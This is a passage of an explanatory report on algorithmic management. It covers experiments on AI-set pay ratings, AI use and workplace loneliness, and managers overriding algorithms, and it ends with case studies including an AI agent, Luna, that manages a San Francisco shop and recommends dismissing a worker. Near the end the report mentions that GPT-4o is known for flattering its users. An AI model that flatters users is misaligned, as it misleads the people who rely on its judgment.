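*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that was closer to a real workplace. The 382 workers, who already played the video game Minecraft, tried to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds while a manager watched. After each round, the manager rated the worker as a beginner, who earned nothing extra, intermediate, who earned an extra 20 cents, or advanced, who earned an extra 50 cents.

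The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four kinds of manager. Human managers were participants who had finished a practice session. One AI manager followed rules based on how quickly a worker progressed towards the pickaxe. The other had learned from people's ratings of gameplay videos. The fourth group had human managers who received the rule-based AI's recommendation before they decided.

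| Manager | Rated "advanced" | Average bonus per round | Fairness and motivation compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29 cents | – |
| Human with AI advice | 31% | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| Rule-based AI | 1% | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| AI trained on video ratings | 1% | 11 cents | Both lower |

The rule-based AI paid workers about 40 per cent less than the human managers did. Even so, the two groups of workers found their evaluations about equally fair and were about equally motivated, although the data do not rule out slightly lower motivation under the AI.

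The 40 per cent loss applied only to the bonus, and everyone also received $7.80 for the session of about 40 minutes. Workers under the rule-based AI lost an average of 33 cents over the three rounds, or about 4 per cent of their total pay. That would be much easier to overlook than a 40 per cent cut in a picker's wages.

The workers also had little way of knowing they were underpaid. They couldn't talk to one another, so those under the AI couldn't find out what the human managers paid. They could only compare the manager's rating with their own initial self-rating. Their self-ratings would have earned them about 28 cents a round, close to what the human managers paid. But the rule-based AI was not clearly more likely than human managers to rate people below their self-rating, and it rated fewer of them as beginners. It saved money mainly by almost never rating anyone as advanced.

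Dong and colleagues offer a different explanation, also backed by evidence. Workers' views of fairness depended heavily on whether a human manager's rating was below, equal to or above their own, but this mattered much less when the rating came from the rule-based AI. The researchers suggest that people see less disrespect in a machine's rating and so react to it less emotionally. This is plausible, but the questionnaires covered fairness and motivation, not anger or hurt.

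The reaction was not always muted. Workers under the harsher AI found their treatment less fair and became less motivated, perhaps because it cut pay further or because it judged in a different way. In Dong and colleagues' earlier experiment on Mechanical Turk, people who wrongly lost a bonus minded just as much when an algorithm had refused it as when a researcher had. In some conditions, workers apparently do not complain when software cuts their pay, but nobody yet knows how common those conditions are at work.

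### What calm acceptance means

Corgnet sees calm as a benefit. A dismissed worker who doesn't feel insulted suffers less, and may be less likely to take out anger on the workers who remain. If the decision was right, resentment would not have helped anyone. A worker who has reason to expect prejudice from a human boss may also be relieved to have a rule applied to her instead.

Dong and colleagues describe "silent exploitation". They argue that anger and complaint have traditionally limited how badly managers can treat people. An employer who cuts wages in person has to face the workers afterwards, some of whom will quit or organise. If the same cut comes from a system that everyone considers impartial, the employer may face much less resistance.

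Complaints also help an employer find faults. Suppose software issues 100 warnings in a month, and 20 of them are due to faulty scanners. If all 20 wrongly warned pickers protest, somebody will probably check the scanners. If only three do, the employer may dismiss their complaints as the usual excuses, and the same mistakes will recur the next month.

The value of calm therefore depends largely on whether the decisions are right and whether the employer has another way to find the wrong ones. Corgnet's algorithm was right by design, at least if productivity is what should count. At Dana's warehouse nobody checks the scanner's figures against anything else, so an error may come to light only if a worker objects. A low number of complaints there does not prove that the system is fair.

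Workers may again raise some of their objections when a human delivers the decision. When human managers in the Minecraft experiment had the AI's advice, workers' sense of fairness again depended on how the rating compared with their own. Dana gets her warning from Colin, so she may be more inclined to dispute it than if it had arrived on her phone. But even with a person in front of her, she did not mention her shoulder. Together with Granulo's results, the experiment suggests that a manager who relies on scores may make workers more willing to object but not more willing to help one another.

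### Questions that used to go to colleagues

Workers can also lose touch with one another when no software is judging them. An employee who once asked a colleague how to word a difficult email can now ask a chatbot, so she has one fewer conversation that day, though her employer may never look at what she typed. This process differs from the one Granulo studied and seems to have different effects.

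Tang and colleagues (2023), in *No Person Is an Island*, studied employees who used AI at work. They expected that employees who spent more time with AI would feel a stronger need for company, which might lead them to help coworkers more. They also expected these employees to feel lonelier, and then to sleep worse and drink more after work. Four studies with 794 employees in Taiwan, Indonesia, the United States and Malaysia generally supported these predictions. The researchers expected the effects to be strongest in people who worry a lot about whether others will accept them.

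In Tang's studies, AI use was associated with more helping among colleagues, whereas in Granulo's, algorithmic management reduced it. The results are compatible, because someone who works with a program all day may welcome a chance to help a colleague, while someone whom a program scores all day may see colleagues as competitors or as numbers. An employee who uses a chatbot while another system rates her could feel both pressures.

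The four studies differ in how well they support a causal claim. The first, which the Institute for Public Relations summarises, was a survey of 166 employees in the biomedical field, and some may have turned to AI because they were already lonely. The team also ran a field experiment, which handles this problem better because researchers, not employees, decide who uses AI. All of this work appeared by June 2023, so the participants' AI systems were probably much less conversational than today's.

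Constance Noonan Hadley of Boston University and Sarah Wright of the University of Canterbury surveyed 1,545 American knowledge workers who regularly used AI, and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'*, 74 per cent used AI for at least one kind of personal or social support, including 64 per cent who asked it for career advice and 35 per cent who used it for emotional support or to cope with stress. Some 52 per cent felt moderately or highly lonely at work, and only 12 per cent said that AI made them feel less lonely.

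The survey cannot show whether using AI contributed to the 52 per cent, because everyone in it used AI regularly and there was nobody to compare them with. Hadley says the data do not indicate that talking to AI makes people lonelier in general. But she now asks AI questions that she used to take to colleagues, experts or research assistants, and she worries that, over the years, people who do this may lose social skills and the trust that comes from asking for help.

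The survey also found that highly lonely employees were much more likely to want to leave their jobs. They were more pessimistic about AI and more often thought their managers were introducing it badly. Loneliness could have caused the pessimism, or a badly run workplace could have caused both.

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews. Many now took their questions to Claude first instead of to a colleague. Some were pleased not to take up other people's time, but others missed the contact, and some senior staff noticed that junior colleagues came to them less often.

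These employees build the technology and probably use it more than almost anyone, so other workplaces may not change in the same way. The study also had no comparison group. But Anthropic sells Claude, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much contact people lose, and the employees interviewed were describing a change they could observe directly.

There is evidence of a similar shift in software development outside Anthropic. In *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report that developers who adopted AI spent less time on project management and coordination, and more on writing code. They count this as a saving, but developers may also have got to know one another through some of that coordination. The change was clearest in open-source projects, which are unusually flexible, while ordinary companies often reorganised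 very little.

Contact with colleagues can affect how hard people work as well as how they feel. In *Peer effects in an automated world*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2023) had people in a laboratory complete a task in sequence, so that each person's work depended on the previous person's. Those who worked with algorithms performed worse than those who worked with other people, especially when their pay depended on the whole team's results. The researchers attribute this to weaker social pressure, since an algorithm, unlike a colleague, doesn't lose money or think less of people when they put in less effort.

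This finding is causal, but it concerns software that replaces a colleague, which a chatbot that answers questions does only partly. At Dana's warehouse, the change could be small at first. A new picker who can't find a shelf asks the handheld device and gets a quicker answer than Dana would have given. This helps him, and it lets Dana keep her pick rate up. But he doesn't learn that she is the person to ask about tipped pallets, and Colin no longer sees new starters go to her.

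## Company records on what happens when managers overrule the system

Colin could have saved Dana's job because he could find out about the dead scanner, which the software had no record of. Many managers overrule software because they believe they have this kind of information. Researchers have used company records and field experiments to check how often overruling it improves results. In the two best-known studies, it mostly made results worse. Managers have done better in newer experiments, at least on certain decisions.

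### Why a simple comparison misleads

The obvious method is to compare cases when managers followed the system with cases when they overruled it. Suppose a company uses a test to help it hire 100 people. For 80 day-shift jobs, the manager hires the top scorers, and 64 of them (80 per cent) stay for a year. The other 20 jobs are night shifts at a remote site. The top scorers would have no way to get home from there at four in the morning, so she overrules the test and hires people with lower scores who live nearby. Ten of these 20 (50 per cent) stay for a year.

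Overruling the test seems to have lowered retention by 30 percentage points, but the company can't tell from its records how many of the top scorers the manager passed over would have lasted on the night shift, because it never hired them. If only eight would have lasted, the manager kept two more people than the test would have. Managers' decisions can also look better than they are if they mostly overrule the system in easy cases that would have turned out well anyway.

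Researchers can address this problem in two main ways. They can compare managers who face similar cases but overrule the system at different rates, or they can persuade a company to ignore some overrides at random.

### Managers who hired against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, compared managers using records from 15 firms that hired for the same low-skilled service job. They could not name the job, but it resembled data entry, marking standardised tests or call-centre work. The firms struggled to keep staff. Half of the workers who had left did so within 99 days, although the firms gave them paid training in their first weeks.

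Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the colour but could still hire whomever they preferred. The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times. Workers hired with it stayed about 25 per cent longer than those hired without it, so the colours contained useful information. Managers could overrule the test throughout, so this gain alone isn't evidence against giving them discretion.

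The researchers counted an "exception" each time a manager hired someone ahead of a better-rated applicant who went unhired, and divided the total by the largest number possible. They didn't count every yellow hire as an override, because some managers had no green applicants left to choose. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. She has made two exceptions, because she hired one yellow ahead of two greens. Hiring both yellows ahead of all three greens would have made six, so her exception rate is a third. The average rate was 22 per cent.

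Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. When a manager's rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) higher, her hires stayed for 6 to 7 per cent less time, or about a week less for a worker who would otherwise have stayed 99 days. Sites where managers made many exceptions also gained less from the test. An exception rate one standard deviation higher eliminated over half of the average benefit.

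The main weakness is that the records show who took a job but not who was offered one. If a green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would wrongly show an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this was less likely.

They also compared people hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the manager had passed over but who started in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4 per cent longer than yellows hired as exceptions, a difference that could be due to chance. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14 per cent longer than reds hired as exceptions, and passed-over yellows stayed roughly 12 per cent longer than those reds. This is the closest the study comes to showing that the exceptions themselves were mistakes. But the comparison includes only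 passed-over applicants who were later hired, and they may have been the best of those passed over.

The researchers found no sign that exceptions improved output per hour at the six firms that recorded it. This makes it less likely that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, not only because they know something useful. They do not conclude that firms should forbid exceptions. A ban could demoralise managers and would waste the useful knowledge some of them have. They also warn that the result may not apply to skilled work or teamwork. The managers in the study interviewed applicants but generally did not supervise them afterwards. Colin can watch Dana at work every day, so he has far more chances than they did to learn something the software lacks and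 to correct a wrong impression of her.

### Merchants and spare parts

Merchants at an American car-parts retailer decide which products each store stocks. An algorithm flagged poor sellers for removal, using data such as local car registrations, the weather and each product's history, and the merchants rejected more than half of its proposals. In a 12-month field experiment, the retailer addressed selection bias by ignoring the merchants' overrides in randomly chosen stores and respecting them in others, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

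Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. The overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent for products new to the market but reduced it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

A new part has no sales history to forecast demand from, but merchants can call a supplier. Car dealers handle most repairs while a car is under warranty, and they buy parts directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn early which parts are failing. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants and suppliers talk about this all the time. The explanation is convincing, though the experiment randomised only whether the company followed the merchants' decisions, not what the merchants knew.

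A later experiment had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the forecasts that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock levels. Profit was 4.92 per cent higher on average than with no human intervention.

The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. According to Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, the tenth of products with the highest gross margin produced about two-thirds of the total benefit, and the next tenth produced nearly all the rest. Merchants also did especially well with new products and large suppliers, which fits the idea that they were passing on what suppliers told them. On some low-margin products, their changes slightly reduced profit. Yet among established products, they changed about 80 per cent of the forecasts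 in both the high-margin and low-margin halves, and a large part of this work brought no benefit.

The appendix also sets out how good an adjustment has to be. Let *e* be the error in the algorithm's forecast and *h* the merchant's adjustment, so that the new error is *e + h*. Its variance, which measures how widely the errors scatter, is:

Var(*e + h*) = Var(*e*) + Var(*h*) + 2 Cov(*e, h*)

The adjustments add their own variance, Var(*h*). They reduce the overall variance only if they offset the algorithm's errors strongly enough, which requires Cov(*e, h*) to be below −½ Var(*h*). In the experiment, Var(*h*) was about 2,361 and Cov(*e, h*) about −2,065, so the adjustments changed the overall variance by about 2,361 − 4,130, a reduction of nearly 1,770.

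A merchant with real information can still make a forecast worse. Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 80 and the true figure will be 90. A merchant who correctly hears that demand is rising but raises the forecast to 110 doubles the error. *Forecast value added in demand planning* pooled around 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while large downward ones usually helped.

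The two experiments don't establish that managers should supply facts and leave the decision to the software. Merchants lost money when they vetoed the software's decisions and made money when they corrected its forecasts, but the experiments involved different decisions and algorithms, and neither compared the two arrangements. Still, the idea is easy to apply in Dana's warehouse. Colin could enter the 12 minutes of scanner failure before the software calculates her rate, which would make her 84 more accurate and leave a record of the fault. The rate still wouldn't account for her shoulder unless the software had a field for it.

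### Prices at Zalando

The online fashion retailer Zalando lets an algorithm set most of its prices, but managers who specialise in one type of clothing can override them with lower ones. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the company secretly blocked these overrides. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

For the first experiment, they predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's, and ranked the overrides by the difference. They took the worse half, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection of them for 15 days. Prices rose by 30 per cent and revenue fell by 60 per cent, but profit rose by 237 per cent. The profit increase is probably so large because profit started from a low base. When the researchers split these products into two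 groups, one group would have made a loss at the managers' prices.

The second experiment blocked overrides of every quality in eight countries for 13 days. Among the products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38 per cent and overall profit did not clearly change. Blocking the overrides with the better predictions reduced profit, so those managers had been increasing it. Blocking the worse ones seemed to raise profit, but that could be due to chance.

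The managers had the advantage of knowing fashion, which changes too fast for sales data to keep up. But they set one discount for every country, while the algorithm could set a different price in each. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happened to the unsold clothes at the end of the season.

Huelden and colleagues recommend blocking only the overrides that are predicted to turn out badly. This is more sensible than allowing or forbidding all overrides, but the filter relies on the company's own predictions. It can catch an override by a manager who forgets that Danes and Italians will pay different prices. But if a manager overrules the system because of a fact missing from the data, such as a broken scanner, the filter can't account for that reason and might well block a good decision.

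### AI interviews with a human decision

The software in all these experiments works from records. Software can now also collect information by talking to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report an experiment in which software interviewed job applicants and recruiters made the final decision. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies.

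The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and the researchers randomised the 67,056 that were eligible. They assigned 40,103 applicants to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human interviewer, and let the other 13,396 choose. The agent introduced itself as an AI and followed the same guide as the recruiters. All applicants then took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

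| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Applicants interviewed by AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer and 17 per cent more likely to be in the job a month after starting. The second figure means eight more people in every thousand applicants. Only 15 per cent of the recruiters surveyed thought that AI interviews would lead to more offers, and nearly half expected worse retention.

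About 60 per cent of those who accepted an offer after an AI interview were still employed after a month, compared with 57 per cent after a human one. This suggests that recruiters had not lowered their standards for applicants they had not met, since the extra hires should then have left sooner. Jabarian and Henkel add in their 2026 revision that the people hired were no less productive.

The researchers think the AI gathered better information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. But about 5 per cent of applicants refused to continue with an AI, and technical faults disrupted 7 per cent of its interviews. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

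The experiment changed two things at once, though. Recruiters who interviewed an applicant also decided on that person, whereas after an AI interview someone with only a recording and a transcript decided. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from separating interviewing from deciding. A group in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided would have shown whether it did.

The voice agent made no recommendations for recruiters to overrule, and there was no group in which software made the offers. The results therefore support letting AI ask the questions, but they don't show whether the recruiters' final decisions were better than a formula's would have been. Recruiters gave less weight to their own score for the conversation, and more to the language test, after an AI interview than after a human one.

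*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, notes that the study covered only one provider, one labour market and one type of job, which limits how far its findings apply elsewhere. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended and has a five-year agreement for further research there. He and Henkel had registered their plans in advance, which limits how much these ties could have affected the analysis. He says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI is currently best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

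### When an override adds something

Managers did best in these studies when they had relevant information that the system lacked. The merchants had information from their suppliers, and Zalando's managers could judge fashion. The hiring managers had an interview, which is a much weaker source if the interviewer mainly learns whom she likes. If Colin walks the floor and reads the fault log, he has a reason to overrule the software, but at his desk he has only the same numbers as the software and his opinion of Dana.

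Colin's advantage would also shrink if an AI agent asked pickers about their gaps. It would then cover only what people won't tell a machine or what nobody thought to ask about.

People have an advantage in unusual cases for a related reason. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes a seller that combined its salespeople with an algorithm trained on their past prices. The algorithm applied their pricing rules consistently, and the salespeople interpreted details that were hard to turn into data. In a field experiment and in simulations, the combination could earn more than either did alone. Meehl's broken-leg example applies here too, as does his warning, since the hiring managers made exceptions far more often than their results justified.

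Changing circumstances can make a system's decisions wrong, because it learns from past data or applies a threshold that someone set earlier. If Dana's employer moves heavy goods to the far end of the building, 90 items an hour becomes a harder target. The shift managers will notice within days, but the threshold will stay wrong until somebody changes it. A burst of overrides after a move like this may be the best evidence that the threshold needs changing.

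Managers also need to learn how their overrides turned out. In experiments on stocking decisions, rapid and repeated feedback helped people see past lucky and unlucky results, according to the University of Alabama's *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*. With slower feedback, one lucky outcome could reinforce a bad strategy. Hoffman and colleagues suggest telling managers more about how their hires perform. Colin can get such feedback only on the pickers he spares, so a manager who spares nobody gets no evidence that he should have spared someone.

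### What tenure and profit leave out

The hiring study counts an exception as a failure if the person leaves early. But a worker may leave after two months because she has found a better job, which benefits her even though the firm loses out. A manager may also have hired someone with a poor score because he thought the questionnaire was unfair to her. If four such people leave early and the fifth stays for years, the manager's decisions look bad on average, though the fifth worker may think he was right to hire her.

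Averages can also hide unequal treatment. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service's partly automated system for matching candidates with vacancies. Overall the groups fared equally, but the audit found disparities by salary and age, and for people who belonged to more than one group. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* argues that letting applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones. A firm that looked only at retention would count offering this choice as an improvement.

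Profit is a reasonable measure for decisions about car parts, but it leaves out the harm to a picker who is wrongly dismissed. Suppose that managers' overrides of dismissal proposals cost a warehouse 5 per cent of its profit but saved the jobs of 30 people a year whom the software would have dismissed because of broken equipment. If profit were the only measure, as in the merchant experiment, the warehouse should stop the overrides. Many people would think that the 30 jobs were worth the money, and the workers had done nothing wrong.

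An employer could hardly repeat that experiment with dismissals, since it would have to randomly dismiss people whom their managers wanted to keep. It could instead keep a few workers whom both the software and the manager wanted to dismiss, and see how they turned out. Without such a test, wrongful dismissals leave almost no trace. Dana's file will list two shortfalls, a warning and an approved proposal, and her replacement may well reach 90 an hour. Anyone who later used the warehouse's records to check the software would count her as a case the software got right.

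## Four documented cases in which a system shaped a dismissal

Dana's file would show nothing wrong. But a dismissed worker can go to a lawyer, a union or a reporter, and the employer may then have to explain how it reached the decision. This happened with warehouse staff in Baltimore, Uber drivers in Europe and schoolteachers in Houston. In a fourth case, at a shop in San Francisco, the employer published the details itself.

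### Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore

A man who lost his job at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse complained that the company was punishing him for legally protected activity. In September 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise, that the man had missed his productivity targets, as many others had. The warehouse had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for the same reason between August 2017 and September 2018.

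The letter became public in April 2019, when The Verge published a report by Colin Lecher. The warehouse then had about 2,500 full-time staff, so it was dismissing more than a tenth of them a year over productivity. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces part of the report under the title *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees* (Lecher, 2019).

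In a letter quoted by Technical.ly, a technology news site, the lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracked each worker's rate and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" about quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon responded that supervisors could override the process, and that the company retrained workers in the slowest five per cent who were missing their targets.

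The company then denied that it dismissed people automatically and said its outside lawyer "had it all wrong", according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. It did not dispute the number. A spokesperson told Business Insider that "approximately 300 employees turned over in Baltimore related to productivity" in the period, and that dismissals there had fallen over the previous two years. "Turned over" is vaguer than the lawyer's wording, since it could include people who resigned before the company could dismiss them.

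The lawyer's statement and Amazon's first reply can both be true. Software can draft a dismissal without a supervisor's input, and the dismissal can then take effect unless a supervisor cancels it. Amazon's later claim that the lawyer was wrong is harder to reconcile with her letter.

Each statement also served Amazon's interests at the time. The worker said that Amazon had retaliated against him, and if supervisors had no input, none of them could have singled him out. Once newspapers were writing about robots firing workers, Amazon had good reason to emphasize the supervisors' role instead. Neither statement is therefore very reliable evidence of what happened in the warehouse.

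The dispute also leaves unclear what the supervisors knew. If Baltimore's supervisors had to ask workers about lost time, as Amazon's 2019 guidance for a New York warehouse required, they had the worker's explanation as well as the scanner's record. But that guidance was for a different site and came from a later year. The most useful missing figure is the number of drafted dismissals that supervisors cancelled. If they cancelled 200 and let 300 proceed, they were probably examining cases, but if they cancelled only two, they may have had little power to override the system in practice.

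### Uber drivers and the reviewers in Kraków

Uber accused a group of drivers from Britain and Portugal of fraud and deactivated their accounts, which ended their access to Uber jobs. The drivers sued in Amsterdam because Uber's international business has its headquarters there. They denied the fraud and said Uber had never properly explained what they were supposed to have done.

EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. Much of the case therefore depended on what Uber's staff had done. Uber said that its software looked for signs of fraud, such as a driver manipulating the app, and that a specialist team then investigated. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this and found that people had made the decisions.

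The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in April 2023. It ruled that Uber had not shown that its employees played much more than a symbolic part in the decisions, or that they had the knowledge and qualifications to make a real difference. The reviewers worked in Kraków, Poland, and the drivers had no chance to give them their side before losing their accounts.

The judges held that Uber had to prove that its reviewers' work was meaningful, and that describing a procedure was not enough. They did not find that the reviewers had left the files unopened. The standard is demanding but reasonable, because only Uber knew what its reviewers did, and a driver can't prove how long somebody in another country spent on his case.

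The missing conversation also matters for accuracy. Suppose a log shows a driver's phone jumping several streets in a few seconds. A program that fakes a location or a poor satellite signal among tall buildings could cause this. A reviewer who sees only the log can't tell which, but the driver might be able to say where he was and show that his phone has done it before. Requiring a second reviewer to agree adds little protection if both read the same log. A second manager looking at the same screen as Colin would probably have approved Dana's dismissal too.

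The court ordered Uber to explain to the drivers the reasoning behind the automated decisions and did not let the company refuse by citing trade secrets. Uber still maintained that people had reviewed the cases, and pointed out that the ruling concerned only a few drivers in specific circumstances. In October 2023 the District Court found that the company had still not given two of the drivers the required explanation, and put the accumulated penalties at €584,000. By then the drivers had been in court for about three years, mostly to learn why they had lost their work.

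### Houston's teachers and a score nobody could check

In Houston, people made the final decisions about teachers' jobs, but nobody in the school district could check one of the main scores they used. The district bought the scores from SAS, a software company whose Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS) estimates how much a teacher adds to students' standardised test results. As a simplified example, if a class's earlier results suggest an average of 70 and it scores 66, the model attributes part of the shortfall to the teacher. The real calculation compares students' progress with that of other students across the state.

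The district combined these scores with principals' ratings of each teacher's classroom practice and professional conduct. It aimed for 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective to leave. In 2012, the education policy researchers Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and Clarin Collins described four Houston teachers who had lost their jobs the year before, partly because of low EVAAS scores.

The local teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. As public employees with contracts, the teachers had a constitutional right to due process, meaning fair treatment by the state before it took away their jobs. They argued that the process could not be fair if a teacher could not find out whether her score was right. SAS treated its equations and code as trade secrets, and the district neither calculated the scores nor audited them.

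In May 2017 Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, ruled that this claim was strong enough to go to trial. He reasoned that a score could be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a typing error in the data or a fault in the code, and that teachers had no meaningful way to discover the error. Their expert witness could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the system than any teacher would get. The district also admitted that it could not promptly correct a single mistake, because recalculating one teacher's score would change everyone else's.

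Smith rejected the teachers' other main arguments. They had said that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions about jobs. He answered that the Constitution allows a government to use a crude measure if it has some rational connection to a legitimate aim, such as better teaching. The district could therefore use an imprecise score, but perhaps not one that teachers could not check.

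A teacher needs to see the calculation to find a specific error, such as the inclusion of a pupil who left in October. If she can see only the result, neither she nor a principal who wants to defend her has anything specific to dispute. Smith thought the remedy was for the district to stop basing such decisions on a secret formula, and he did not think SAS had to publish its code. The Amsterdam judges, applying a different law, ordered the company in their case to explain itself.

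The principals were in some ways better placed than Uber's reviewers, because they could sit in on lessons and gather evidence about a teacher that did not come from EVAAS. But the teachers alleged that the district pressed principals to bring their classroom ratings into line with the scores. If it did, the ratings were no longer independent evidence, and their agreement with the scores could not corroborate them. Smith threw out the claim based on this allegation because he thought even such a policy would be rational.

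The case never went to trial. The district had already let its contract with SAS lapse, and in October 2017 it agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers had no way to verify the scores. It also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The ruling gives little direct help to someone like Dana, because American constitutional due process protects people from the government, not from a private warehouse.

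### A shop with an AI agent as manager

Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 with an AI agent, Luna, as its manager. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, had given Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired the staff. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) reports that at the launch the company said "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", adding "for now".

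On 14 August Andon Labs announced in a blog post that, to its knowledge, Luna had become the first AI boss to fire a human employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The announcement looks exaggerated because, according to the post, people prompted the decision, supplied a crucial fact and carried out the dismissal.

Luna wrote a staff handbook before hiring anyone. *A real-life Terminator*, an article from the magazine Inc. reprinted in The Star, reports that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna then stopped applying these rules. Andon Labs says the handbook "disappeared from Luna's memory", although the text must still have existed somewhere, since Luna later found it. An agent of this kind works from the text in its current input and has to look up anything older, so a saved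 rule has no effect if nothing prompts the agent to search for it.

The most detailed account of what followed comes from TechFeed, a Japanese news service that summarised an article by The Decoder. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. On one shift when the worker was alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. The worker also bought snacks with the company card after Luna had withdrawn its permission. Barmann (2026) recounts in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* that Luna replied "STOP" when the worker announced a trip to the store with nobody else in the shop.

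Andon Labs eventually told Luna to make "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and proposed a warning. A staff member then pointed out that there had already been several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the full history and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. As an alternative, it suggested a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan.

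People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had advised that someone break the news in a conversation, and the company admitted that Luna "needed a nudge".

Published accounts differ on which model ran Luna. The Star and TechFeed name Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, whereas The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* names the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna was more likely running on Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal, because the articles that name it closely follow Andon Labs' post. Luna may have run on Sonnet earlier in the year.

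A more important disagreement is whether the worker had received warnings. The Next Web writes that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers, then decided to fire one* gives a similar version. The Star writes that Luna routinely forgave the worker. In an earlier post, Andon Labs had reported that Luna and Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm, gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. A written warning could have followed later, but if Luna had issued it and kept a record, it is odd that a person had to bring it up.

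The earlier warning changed the outcome. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* likewise describes Luna moving from a formal warning to dismissal only after further prompting. Under Luna's own policy, a worker with no written warning should receive one, while a worker who already had one could be dismissed. The people reviewing Luna's recommendation were therefore checking a conclusion based partly on what their own staff member had told it. If the staff member had been mistaken about the warning, Luna would have repeated the mistake and given additional reasons for the dismissal.

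There is no sign that this happened, and most employers would probably have dismissed someone with this record. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human manager would have dismissed the employee much earlier. He also said that the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and that he considered this one neither. That review is narrower than asking whether dismissal was the best choice or whether the improvement plan was worth trying.

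Barmann thought the humans seemed to have led Luna to the decision. The question of whether the worker was "really the right fit" supports this, since people rarely ask it about someone they want to keep. An employer with worse intentions could keep asking an agent until it recommended the dismissal they wanted, then present the recommendation as impartial advice. The software would then get the blame for a decision people had made, which is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone.

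### Replaying the decision with other models

Andon Labs gave the same scenario to seven AI models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs gave no reason for the difference. The more capable models generally chose dismissal more consistently. Andon Labs also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model known for flattering its users, after someone on X predicted that it would not dismiss the worker. The model recommended dismissal in 20 per cent of runs.

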